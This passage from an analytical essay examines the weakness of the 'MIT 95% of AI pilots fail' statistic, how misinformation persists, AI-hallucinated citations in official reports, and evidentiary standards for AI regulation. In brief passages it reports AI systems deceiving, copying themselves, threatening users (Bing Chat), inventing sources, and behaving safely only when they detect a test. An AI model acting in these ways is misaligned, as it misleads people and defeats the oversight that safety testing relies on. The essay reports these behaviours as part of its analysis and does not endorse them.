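The sample is also too small for a precise answer. If the 5% refers to the 52 organisations, it represents two or three of them. Three successes out of 52 would be compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 1% to 16%, even if the organisations had been picked at random, which they weren't. The corrected figure of 25% is even less precise, because 20% of 52 is about ten organisations, and three successes in ten would be compatible with a true rate of 7% to 65%. The 25% is a better reading of the chart than the 95%, but it doesn't support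 a general claim about how often AI pilots succeed.

### From a business newsletter to the stock market

The story became widely known after Fortune published a newsletter by Estrada (2025), *MIT report: 95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing*, on 18 August 2025. The newsletter introduced another test of success, "rapid revenue acceleration", and described the evidence as 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, well over twice the numbers in the report. Estrada had interviewed the lead author, Aditya Challapally, so the larger numbers may have come from him or from an earlier draft. They spread with the headline, and Storyboard18's *Study finds 95% of companies see no return on AI investments* (2025), published six weeks later, still cited the 350 employees.

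Three days after the first story, Fortune's AI editor reported in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* that shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies linked to AI had fallen significantly that week (Kahn, 2025). The Law Gazette, a magazine for solicitors in England and Wales, later described an academic study credited with wiping a trillion dollars off AI stocks.

The trillion-dollar figure needs as much checking as the 95% figure. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said around the same time that parts of the AI market were in a bubble, and traders were reacting to both stories. Kahn thought they were looking for reasons to sell. He also noted that the market had not reacted to an earlier survey in which 88% of AI pilots never reached production. The report may have contributed to the fall, but nobody has shown by how much.

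### The rebuttals and the authors' silence

The most damaging criticism came in the same week as the headlines, in a LinkedIn post by Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton School, now titled *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence* (2025). Werbach had read the report several times and found no support for the claim that 95% of organisations got zero return. The interviewers' list of questions included one about returns, but the report doesn't give the answers. It describes its implementation figures as only "directionally accurate", which is a weak basis for a number as exact as 95%. Werbach called on NANDA to release its data or retract the report.

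Other critics pointed out that NANDA stood to gain from the report's conclusions. *The GenAI Divide* blames failures on tools that cannot learn or remember, and recommends AI agents and the standards that connect them, including NANDA's own. Raynovich (2025), in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, suspected that the report was marketing. Kahn mentioned the same incentive but saw no sign that NANDA had skewed its results. Raynovich's own counter-evidence, a database of more than 130 companies reporting gains from AI, is no better as a measure of success rates, because he sells access to it and, as he admits, it collects successes.

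Wiblin (2026), of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gave the fullest rebuttal in an episode recorded in February 2026, explaining the change of denominator and arriving at the figure of a quarter. The episode's written summary then made a similar mistake. Challapally and colleagues wrote that workers at over 90% of the companies they surveyed regularly used personal AI tools, but the summary said that over 90% of staff at all the companies did. One of Challapally and colleagues' own charts makes the same mistake. Wiblin also said that a quarter of custom AI applications "rapidly turn a profit", but Challapally and colleagues counted an application as a success if it had a marked effect on productivity, and the evidence for that effect was a remark in an interview.

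The authors labelled their findings preliminary, warned that organisations willing to talk might differ from others, and noted that six months could be too short to judge a complex system. They do not seem to have answered Werbach, who filled in the request form that the website offered in place of the report and received nothing. Thirteen months later, the management writer Zava (2026), in *The MIT '95% of AI Pilots Fail' Statistic Doesn't Hold Up*, found that the report's original address led to a general page about the project. None of these critics mentions a data release, a correction or a retraction.

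### Where people still use it

Much of the figure's later use comes from people who know about the objections. LeadDev's *If 95% of generative AI pilots fail, what's going wrong?* (2025), published three months after Werbach's post, concedes that the data are "scant" and then draws lessons from the failures. iStart's *95% of genAI projects failing on ROI* quotes Werbach's criticism under a headline that states the claim as fact. Readers who saw only the headlines would have seen the number twice more without learning that it had been challenged.

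A weak figure can also be useful to people who disagree with it, because it makes their own results look newsworthy. *Is India ready for agentic AI?*, by the consulting firm EY, cites the 95% failure rate as one side of a debate, then contrasts it with the firm's own survey of 200 Indian companies.

None of the critics identifies a law or government report that relied on the 95%. The closest connection is in a news story, London Loves Tech's *Bank of England warns the AI boom could end in bust*, which mentions the MIT research when covering the Bank's warning about AI share prices. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 2 October 2025* (2025) does not mention the research. The committee based its concern on prices relative to earnings and on the five largest companies' share of the American market, which was close to 30%. It listed disappointing adoption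 of AI as one possible trigger for a fall, but gave no figure for it. A reader of the news story could easily think that the Bank shared MIT's view.

### Three effects from psychology, and one that failed

Experiments suggest several reasons why a discredited number continues to influence people. The first is anchoring, in which a number someone has just considered pulls their own estimate towards it. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes an experiment with a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then estimated it. The median estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65, although participants could see that the wheel had nothing to do with the United Nations.

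Anchoring of this kind has replicated well. In 2014 Richard Klein and colleagues repeated four anchoring questions with more than 6,000 people in the first "Many Labs" project, and the effects were larger than in the original study. A weaker version did not hold up. A 2008 experiment had suggested that people predicted higher sales for the same phone when it was called the P97 than when it was called the P17. When the second Many Labs project repeated the test with nearly 7,000 people, the effect shrank from 0.30 standard deviations to 0.04.

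Anchoring probably won't affect a manager who scrolls past the 95% figure. But a manager who hears it in a meeting and asks whether their own company will do better or worse is making the same kind of comparison as the people watching the wheel, and may settle on a failure rate of 80% without any evidence for that figure either.

The second is the illusory truth effect, the tendency to find a statement more believable because it is familiar. In *The Trajectory of Truth* (2021), Emma Henderson, Daniel Simons and Dale Barr had 567 people read trivia statements and later rate the truth of a mixture of old and new ones. On a seven-point scale, repeated statements averaged 4.52 and new ones 4.14. The gap was largest when people rated the statements within minutes, and much smaller but still present after a month. A difference of 0.38 points will not convert a firm sceptic, but it could matter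 more for someone with no opinion who keeps seeing the same headline.

The third is the continued influence effect, in which people keep relying on information they know is wrong. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994) had participants read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard, and a later one said the cupboard had been empty. Many participants remembered the correction but still blamed the paint and gas when asked, for example, why there was so much smoke. They did so less often when the correction came with another explanation, such as evidence of arson.

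Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that misinformation still had a small effect, on average, after it was corrected (a correlation of 0.05). Corrections worked less well when the misinformation came from a credible source, when people had heard it several times, and when the correction arrived late. All three conditions applied to most people who heard that "MIT" had found a 95% failure rate.

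The warehouse experiment also points to a gap in the rebuttals, which offer no replacement for the old figure. Werbach correctly noted that the report's failure to prove that AI deployments fail "does not, of course, mean they are successful", but this leaves anyone who wants a failure rate without one. Zava mentions an October 2025 survey in which about three in four business leaders reported positive returns from AI, but this can't replace the old figure because the survey didn't ask whether a pilot had a marked effect on profit.

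A fourth effect, known as the "backfire effect", has failed to replicate. In *When Corrections Fail* (2010), the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that American conservatives who read a correction became more likely to believe that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people for *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019) and found none that reliably backfired. Nyhan accepted in 2021 that backfire does not explain why false beliefs last. He thought it more likely that the benefit of a correction fades, or that politicians and the media drown it out.

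These results suggest that psychology explains only part of why the 95% figure persists. People who read a correction mostly accept it, at least for a while, though the participants in these studies were judging trivia and fictional fires, not defending a budget. The larger problem is that few people who repeat a number ever read a correction of it.

### Corrections without an owner

News of even a formal retraction spreads poorly. Jodi Schneider and colleagues (2020) studied citations of a clinical trial report that a medical journal had retracted in 2008 because its author falsified data. Scientists kept citing it for more than a decade, and 107 of the 112 later citations whose context the researchers could examine did not mention the retraction. This happened in a field with journals, databases and official retraction notices, while slides in company presentations have no comparable system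 for corrections.

It is also unclear who is responsible for the 95% figure. The claim that 95% of *pilots* fail is largely a headline writer's version of a muddled report, so NANDA could say that journalists distorted it. Fortune could answer that it was quoting a report with MIT's name on it, whose lead author had given an interview. MIT could point to the disclaimer that the views were the authors' own. Other organisations, including a law firm, host copies of the report on their websites, and NANDA cannot change those copies.

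MIT Sloan, by contrast, had published the ransomware paper on its own site, so it had the authority to take the paper down and, once the criticism became embarrassing, a reason to do so.

### Numbers that arrive after the decision

These explanations assume that people use a number to find something out. Carol Weiss, a sociologist who studied how governments use social science, thought this was only one possibility. In *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979), she described seven ways of using research. In the textbook case, officials have a problem, look up the evidence and then decide. In what she called the political model, they have already taken a position for reasons of interest or ideology and use research as ammunition for it. Weiss did not object to this as long as they did not distort the findings and their opponents had access to the same research.

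Both of those conditions failed in August 2025. The first failed once "95% of organisations" had become "95% of pilots", and the second because opponents could not easily get NANDA's report.

Christina Boswell, a political scientist at the University of Edinburgh, took the argument further in *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge* (2009), a study of immigration policy in Britain, Germany and the European Commission. She found that organisations use research symbolically as well as to improve policy. They use it to lend weight to a position in a dispute, which she calls substantiating use, and to show that they consult experts and can therefore make sound decisions, which she calls legitimising use. The content of the research hardly matters for legitimising use, as long as it looks respectable.

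This helps to explain why refutation has so little effect. Suppose a finance director has decided to postpone spending on AI because money is short, and puts the 95% figure on a slide. Werbach's post gives the director no reason to change the decision, since the number was never the reason for it, and the easiest response is to leave the slide alone. The business author Tim Sanders similarly complained that the NANDA story gave leaders who already had reservations "cover to pause".

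Boswell's evidence comes from immigration departments, so it cannot show how often company boards behave this way. But her account implies that a number used as justification will stay in use after it is refuted, until someone offers a replacement that serves the same purpose.

### Whether such figures do any harm

A number might seem harmless if people cite it only to support a decision they have already made. Reuter came close to this view of drug statistics, and some evidence supports it here. Investors had other reasons to sell, the Bank of England reached its warning without the 95%, and no known policy depends on that figure.

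One way to test the view is to ask whether a plausible correction would change the decision. For example, a company might be considering 20 pilots at £100,000 each and expect £1 million from every success.

| Success rate | Successful pilots | Total cost | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | £2 million | £1 million |
| 25% | 5 | £2 million | £5 million |

At a 5% success rate the company loses half its money, and at 25% it more than doubles its money. A board that believed the headline would cancel the programme, although the report's own chart, read correctly, supports keeping it. If each success were worth £10 million, the programme would be profitable at either rate, so the error would not matter. Relying on a bad number therefore does direct harm when the decision is close.

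A figure can also mislead without changing any single decision. Weiss believed that research influences policy mostly by slowly changing what officials take for granted, and she warned that bad findings spread in the same way as good ones. Someone who assumes that nearly all AI projects fail may ask fewer questions about job losses or security, because a technology that doesn't work seems to need little preparation. The 95% figure is especially poor grounds for that complacency because its evidence comes from the first half of 2025, and AI models have improved enormously since.

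The 95% figure also lacks a baseline. The software engineer Goedecke asked how often ordinary company IT projects fail. If they fail nearly as often, even an accurate 95% would reflect a problem with IT projects in general more than with AI.

### Invented sources in official documents

AI is itself a newer source of bad evidence. A language model asked for references can produce "hallucinations", citations that look right but refer to sources that don't exist. Such citations led South Africa's communications department to withdraw its draft national AI policy. The department published the draft for comment on 10 April 2026 and withdrew it on 26 April, according to DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026).

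At least six of the 67 academic references in South Africa's draft AI policy were fictitious. The African Mirror's *South Africa's AI policy cited fake research created by AI* pointed out that some attached the names of respected scholars to work they had never written. The Next Web reported that the Cabinet had approved the draft in March, so the references had passed several offices without anyone looking them up. The minister, Solly Malatsi, said the failure had compromised the policy's credibility. Fasken's *The hallucinatory irony of it all* (2026) reproduces his statement that the "most plausible explanation" was that staff had included AI-generated citations without checking them.

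Rest of World, a publication that covers technology outside the West, set the case beside four others.

| Document | Problem | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| US government report on children's health, May 2025 | Studies that do not exist | The White House blamed "formatting issues" and posted a corrected version within hours |
| Deloitte report for Australia's employment department, 2025 | Invented references, according to academics, and made-up quotations | Deloitte corrected it and refunded part of its fee |
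| Deloitte health report for Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada, 2025 | Invented citations | Deloitte corrected it, and the province made bidders disclose their use of AI |
| Two threat reports from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, 2025 | 26 incorrect footnotes out of 492 in one of them | The agency admitted the errors and revised a report |
| South Africa's draft AI policy, April 2026 | At least six fictitious sources out of 67 | The minister withdrew it |

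The evidence that AI was responsible varies by case. In Australia, Deloitte admitted using AI. In the American report, dozens of footnotes contained "oaicite", a marker that OpenAI's software leaves in citations, as Tech Policy Press' *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* explains. In South Africa, the minister's best guess is still that AI was responsible.

Rest of World's own article contains a figure that looks wrong. It reports that Deloitte refunded $290,000 of the $440,000 it had charged the Australian government. But A$440,000 was worth about US$290,000 at the time, so the reported refund may be the full contract price converted to US dollars. A person combining figures from two news reports could easily make this mistake without using AI.

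### The consultancies' reports

Consultancies have had similar trouble with reports they published to attract clients. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations, examined an October 2025 KPMG report on AI agents and found that only five of its 45 citations were accurate (GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, 2026). GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding errors, and it defined inaccuracy broadly. Of the other 40 citations, 28 led to real sources but had altered titles, authors or dates, and 12 were too vague to trace, so reporting that "40 of 45 sources were invented" would create a new mythical number.

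Of the 33 sources that GPTZero could identify, 12 supported KPMG's claim, seven partly supported it and 14 did not. KPMG cited a 2019 press release that never mentions AI as evidence that a Japanese railway was using AI agents. The "agents" in a source about the Dutch telecoms company KPN were people.

GPTZero's commercial interest matters less here because the organisations KPMG described could check the claims themselves. Transport for London, the bank UBS, Swiss Federal Railways and Britain's National Health Service all told the Financial Times that they disputed KPMG's account of how they used AI. KPMG then withdrew the report, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*. It is still unconfirmed how much of the report AI wrote (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1563*, 2026).

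Invented sources can also go through citation laundering, as one listed in an EY report did. A British financial technology magazine published a blog post claiming that customers leave more than $200 billion in loyalty points unused each year, and credited a McKinsey report that does not exist. Six months later, a report by EY's Canadian firm made the claim in nearly the same words and listed the same nonexistent report among its sources. A Canberra Times article, carried by more than 60 Australian newspapers, then cited EY's report. When GPTZero asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity about loyalty fraud, all three drew on EY's report.

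EY recalled the report in May 2026, according to *AI content review is crucial* in the accountancy magazine AB. A recall removes the original but doesn't correct what 60 newspapers printed. Edward Tian, GPTZero's chief executive, says people and AI systems both repeat what well-known firms publish, and calls the resulting errors "secondary hallucinations" (The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies*).

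### Why an invented source is easier to catch

Invented sources and weak sources need different checks. Anyone can expose an invented source in a few minutes, without expertise, by searching for it and failing to find it. A dead link alone proves little, since publishers move and delete pages. A failed search is embarrassing for the institution and hard to dispute, so institutions act on it, and South Africa's draft lasted 16 days.

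To expose a real but weak source, a critic has to read it, understand its method and notice that the conclusion does not follow. Experts may then disagree about how bad it is, and the institution that cited it can always answer that the source exists. *The GenAI Divide*, for example, has real authors, dates and interviews, and it does contain the 95% figure.

A claim can still be true if a chatbot invented its source, and a writer can sometimes find real research to support it. Deloitte republished both its reports with new citations. But if a conclusion stays the same when its sources are replaced, the original sources cannot have been the reason for it. They were there to make the document look well researched, which is close to what Boswell meant by legitimising use.

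Software such as GPTZero's will probably make invented citations rarer, because it automates the search for a source. Checking only whether a source exists will not help with the 95% figure, because its source, *The GenAI Divide*, is real.

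## How much evidence a policy claim about AI should need

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. He wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Several members of Congress had also opposed the bill, partly because there was little scientific evidence that advanced models caused mass casualties. Critics of that reasoning answer that good evidence could be unavailable until a catastrophe happens.

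The two sides could agree on every fact about existing models and still disagree about the bill. Checking a claim's source and method shows how reliable it is, but a government also has to decide how reliable it must be to base a decision on it.

### Strength, standard and burden of proof

People who ask whether there is "enough evidence" may be asking how strong the evidence is, how strong it must be to justify a particular decision (the evidentiary standard), or who has to supply it (the burden of proof). Courts treat these as separate questions. A witness's statement may be strong enough for the police to search a house but too weak to convict the homeowner, and the state has to produce it in both cases.

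In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists must decide how much evidence is enough to accept a hypothesis, and that the answer depends on how serious a mistake would be. A factory needs to be surer that a medicine isn't poisonous than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report a probability and let others decide what to do about it. This would suit AI policy well if researchers could always supply a probability, but often they can only grade the strength of the evidence.

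In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to developers losing control of an AI system, such as strategic deception and the system's ability to copy itself. Three of the researchers separately scored each study on whether it measured the right thing, covered all of it and would apply outside the laboratory.

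They rated six of the eight properties, and loss of control as a whole, "weakly plausible." This label describes the evidence and is not a probability, so it doesn't mean the danger is unlikely. It applies only to models available up to mid-2025.

A regulator can't choose a policy from that rating alone. It may justify paying for better tests, which Uuk and colleagues recommend, but be far too weak to justify a ban.

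### The case for demanding evidence first

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. Its main demand, as quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), is that the risks behind any "highly committal policy" should "meet a high evidentiary standard". Bommasani's group therefore wanted the standard to rise with the commitment, and did not want governments to wait for proof before taking any action.

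One premise of this position is that mistaken rules are hard to undo. A requirement to run a useless test can last for decades, because officials know how to enforce it and companies have already paid to comply. But a technology can be just as hard to remove once hospitals and banks have rebuilt their work around it, and a developer that publishes an open model cannot recall the copies.

The position also assumes that better evidence will arrive in time. Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024) objects that a disaster can be predictable even if it has no precedent. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine flights before breaking apart on its tenth. A shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of disaster per flight would survive nine flights 39% of the time (0.9⁹), so Challenger's record was weak evidence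 of safety. The objection is sound, but it doesn't help a government decide which of the many predictions of unprecedented disaster to act on. Anyone who warns of an AI disaster needs specific reasons, as engineers had for worrying about Challenger.

Another premise is that focusing on unproven risks draws money and attention away from proven ones, such as scams and sexual images made without consent. Uuk and colleagues accept that regulators shouldn't neglect better-supported risks, but warn that risks with complicated causes may look less well supported than risks with simple causes, even when the danger is comparable.

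Politicians often go further than Bommasani's group and treat a lack of recorded harm as a sign of safety. Jacob Helberg, a policy adviser quoted by Casper and colleagues, said there hadn't been "massive evidence" of discrimination by AI. How much this shows depends on how well anyone has looked. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a harm is real, and a study then finds no sign of it. If the study would have detected a real harm 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 1%. If it would have detected one only 20% of the time, the chance barely moves:

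(10% × 80%) ÷ (10% × 80% + 90%) = 8.2%.

A discrimination test that checks only for openly prejudiced statements would miss subtler bias. Developers can train a language model not to make such statements, but researchers still find bias in the words it associates with different groups.

### The case against waiting

Casper and colleagues agree that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone what they call substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do. But they see weak evidence as a reason to adopt process regulation, which governs how developers work, because such rules produce evidence. In food law, a nutrition label is a process rule, while a ban on an ingredient is substantive. They list 15 process measures for AI, including registering the most advanced models, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

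Some researchers argue that existing evidence about AI is biased because companies pay for much of the research and choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat assistant threatened some users in February 2023. But Uuk and colleagues note that there is also pressure in the other direction, because studies reporting striking dangers attract more attention than studies that find nothing.

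Casper and colleagues also point to the history of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which used calls for more research to delay regulation. They print three quotations without names and invite readers to guess which are about AI. One comes from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from the letter by members of Congress about SB 1047. The quotations do sound alike, but people with honest doubts about weak evidence would say similar things. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so the doctor was asking for proof that largely existed. Nobody had comparable evidence about AI and mass casualties in 2024.

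Critics of *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* make a fairer complaint about disclosure. The article did not list the ties that five of its 17 authors had to companies that regulation might affect, including Meta and Databricks. Readers should have known about these ties, although they don't make the argument wrong. Bommasani's group has since listed such ties.

Their case depends most on the premise that process rules cost very little. They call the risk of registering the wrong companies "practically negligible" next to the dangers of AI, but they give no figure for the cost of any of the 15 measures. A claim that a rule costs very little needs evidence, just as a claim that AI is dangerous does. They do have some evidence, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly promised to carry out the more burdensome measures, such as risk assessments.

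The two camps now want many of the same policies. Bommasani's group has called on governments to make companies disclose more about their safety practices, to monitor harm after release and to protect outside researchers from legal action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers, also recommends that governments establish "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for leading developers. The camps still disagree about whether governments should restrict developers before that evidence arrives.

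### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect and assess. If governments act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm. The report, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, recommends no particular policy.

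The report's own findings show how quickly evidence goes out of date. In February 2026 it reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. By December, the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The report's leaders had already had to publish an early update to the previous edition. Their article *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl) explained that one report a year was not enough.

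Agreeing in advance what evidence would lead to what action can reduce the delay. For example, a government and a developer might agree that the developer will restrict access to a model if people without scientific training complete a dangerous laboratory task twice as often with the model as without it. People who disagree about whether this will happen can still agree on what to do if it does. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, argued that anyone sincerely committed to evidence-based regulation should name such triggers, since otherwise "evidence-based" may just be a way to avoid acting.

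This is a good way to check sincerity, but a trigger is only as reliable as the test it depends on. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model could behave safely in the test and never set off the trigger.

### When a poor probability matters

A simple rule shows how strong the evidence needs to be for some decisions. Suppose a loss *L* will occur with probability *p* if the government does nothing, and a measure costing *C* would prevent a share *r* of that loss. On average the measure saves *p* × *r* × *L*, so it pays when

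*p* > *C* ÷ (*r* × *L*).

If the loss is £100 billion and the measure would prevent 20% of it, a measure costing £1 billion pays when the probability is above 5%:

£1 billion ÷ (0.2 × £100 billion) = 5%.

If the measure costs £0.1 billion, the threshold is 0.5%.

| Probability of the loss | Average saving | Net result, £1 billion measure | Net result, £0.1 billion measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | £0.02 billion | −£0.98 billion | −£0.08 billion |
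| 1% | £0.2 billion | −£0.8 billion | +£0.1 billion |
| 3% | £0.6 billion | −£0.4 billion | +£0.5 billion |
| 10% | £2 billion | +£1 billion | +£1.9 billion |

An official who puts the probability at 1% and one who puts it at 10% should both support the cheaper measure, so they don't need to settle their disagreement first. Whether they should support the more expensive measure depends on which estimate is closer to the truth. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) similarly recommends asking whether the same action would be justified under every credible possibility.

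The rule also shows what better evidence is worth. Suppose officials think the probability is either 2% or 10%, with equal likelihood. The average is 6%, which gives the £1 billion measure an expected gain of £0.2 billion. If a study revealed the true figure, they could adopt the measure only if it was 10%. They would then gain £1 billion half the time and nothing otherwise, or £0.5 billion on average. The study is therefore worth up to £0.3 billion, minus any expected losses from waiting for it.

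The same study is worth nothing for the £0.1 billion measure, because officials would go ahead whatever the study found. This supports Casper and colleagues' position on cheap process rules and the position of Bommasani's group on expensive commitments.

Public debate is mostly about the probability, but the other inputs matter as much. If the measure would prevent only 2% of the loss, the probability needed to justify spending £1 billion rises from 5% to 50%. If it would prevent 0.5%, the threshold is 200%, so no probability could justify the spending. A campaigner can therefore be right about the danger but propose a law that isn't worth passing. The size of the loss may also be a vendor's figure, and overstating it tenfold makes the threshold ten times too low.

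### Where the rule breaks down

The rule treats every loss as a sum of money that later gains could make up for, which isn't true of human extinction. Assigning extinction an enormous monetary value doesn't solve the problem. If the loss is set at £100 trillion, the £1 billion measure is worth its cost at any probability above 0.005%. If the loss is infinite, any probability above zero justifies any cost. The same reasoning would also justify the opposite policy, because someone could claim a tiny chance that slowing AI down will leave humanity without a cure for some future plague.

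The evidence needed for a policy should depend partly on which choices can be reversed. A government that delays the release of an open model can end the delay, but nobody can withdraw the model once people have copied it. That is a reason to accept weaker evidence for a short delay than for a permanent ban. But a delay also does harm, and some of that harm may be permanent, such as the death of a patient whom the model would have helped to treat.

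The rule also fails when nobody can narrow down the probability, and many people doubt that anyone can do this for an AI catastrophe. If credible estimates run from 0.01% to 20%, both thresholds in the example fall within that range.

The precautionary principle, which comes from environmental policy, is meant for such cases. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026), a paper about whether AI systems might be conscious, summarises it as the rule that a lack of full scientific certainty shall not postpone cost-effective protection. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) lists three conditions for using it: scientific uncertainty about a potential harm, harm that would be serious or irreversible, and a greater risk from doing nothing than from a proportionate measure.

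The last condition is a problem because comparing the risk of doing nothing with the risk of acting requires some idea of the missing probability. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) reaches the same difficulty by arguing that the precautionary principle applies only above some threshold of probability, so people who can't tell whether a risk is above the threshold can't apply the principle with confidence. The principle does rebut the argument that a government must do nothing until it is certain, but it can't settle whether the government should spend £0.1 billion or £1 billion.

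The rule also ignores who bears the losses. If a company earns £2 billion from a product that imposes an expected loss of £1 billion on strangers, the total is positive, but the strangers never agreed to the risk. The *Singapore Consensus* cites an estimate that 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI. They would suffer in a global catastrophe after receiving few of the direct benefits. A government could reasonably require more protection than the rule recommends, or make the company compensate the people it harms.

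### Who has to supply the evidence

Several proposals would make AI companies show that their systems are safe. One would require a "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument that a system meets the regulator's standard. According to *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), these proposals share the reasoning that companies know more about their models than regulators do. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict AI. The two views are partly compatible, since a government could justify requiring tests and then leave companies to produce the results.

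Companies have a reason not to produce evidence of risks voluntarily. Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance warning that if an engineer emails a supervisor about a possible danger in a design, an opposing lawyer may later use the email in court. If regulators can act only on evidence from a company's own files, the company is safer recording little about risks, and a duty to document them removes that option.

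*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 proposed US federal rules and requests for information related to AI, using language models to find and help classify the sources that commenters cited. In comments of equal length, businesses introduced less evidence, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited significantly more research and law.

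This counts against the fear that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material, at least through public comments. It doesn't show that the other groups' evidence was better, because the study counted sources without judging whether they supported the claims. The study also left out reports that commenters attached separately, and could not cover what companies told officials in private.

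Shifting the burden of proof to developers also has limits. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that current tests show a model's visible behavior but can't establish what goes on inside it or how it will behave over long periods of independent work. No available test could satisfy a law that required a developer to prove that a model will never deceive anyone. Such a law would amount to a ban, and a government that wants a ban should defend it openly as one.

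Regulators who have to prove danger face a similar obstacle. Uuk and colleagues point out that the most realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities may be irresponsible to run. Nobody should release a system onto the internet to find out whether it can spread beyond human control, for example. When neither side can get the evidence, the side with the burden of proof loses, so deciding who bears that burden effectively decides the policy.

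### Whether claims of benefit should meet the same standard

The best argument for a single standard is that claims of benefit and claims of risk enter the same calculation. Officials often estimate the cost of slowing AI down from a forecast of its benefits. Suppose a safety measure would sacrifice 1% of the yearly gain that AI is expected to bring to Britain in 2030, and would prevent the same £20 billion of losses as in the earlier example. If the gain is £400 billion, as Public First forecast, the measure costs £4 billion and is worthwhile only if the probability of the loss is above 20%. If the gain is £120 billion, as the government later estimated, the measure costs £1.2 billion and the probability need only be above 6%. An inflated forecast of benefits can therefore lead officials to reject a worthwhile safety measure, just as an underestimate of the risk can.

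The best argument against a single standard of evidence is that wrongly doubting a warning of catastrophe can be harder to correct than wrongly doubting a benefit. A government can usually collect much of a delayed benefit later, but it may be unable to recover from a catastrophe. Uuk and colleagues add that a uniform standard may favour risks with simple causes, and they want regulators to adjust the evidence they expect to the kind of risk.

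Requiring less evidence for complicated risks could go too far, because people could then reduce the evidence they need by telling a more complicated story. Sceptics could fairly ask why loss of control should get this allowance when a complicated forecast of economic growth should not.

The argument from unequal consequences is good, but it concerns how strong the evidence for a decision must be and gives no reason to grade evidence more generously. A survey with a poor sample is equally poor whether it predicts prosperity or extinction. The standard should depend on what the government proposes to do. Banning a technology requires strong evidence of risk, so a warning may have to meet the higher standard. Committing public money to data centres for 20 years requires strong evidence of benefit. Sceptical claims need the same treatment, because a minister who cancels safety research on the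 grounds that AI doesn't work is also relying on evidence.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Many who want better evidence ask for proof of marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people could already do with existing tools. A chatbot that repeats instructions from a public library adds little, however alarming the instructions are. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into six steps for assessing the misuse of open models. The steps are to name the threat, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, show what the models add, consider how easily society could defend itself, and state the assumptions made.

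Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework's steps to seven studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it isn't enough on its own to show added risk. The framework also supports some warnings. People had long been able to make fake sexual images with photo-editing software, but open models made it much easier to do this to a specific person, and Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk considerable.

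A February 2024 assessment rated the added risk from automated searches for software flaws as low. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues reported that an AI agent had found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software during one competition, and that criminals were using general-purpose AI. Findings about added risk should be dated, and officials should not rely on them after the models have changed.

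Some people use the demand for evidence to argue against changing the law. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in 2024 that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand the marginal risks of AI. This is a reasonable requirement for costly restrictions, but applying it to every new rule would also block rules that make companies supply the missing information.

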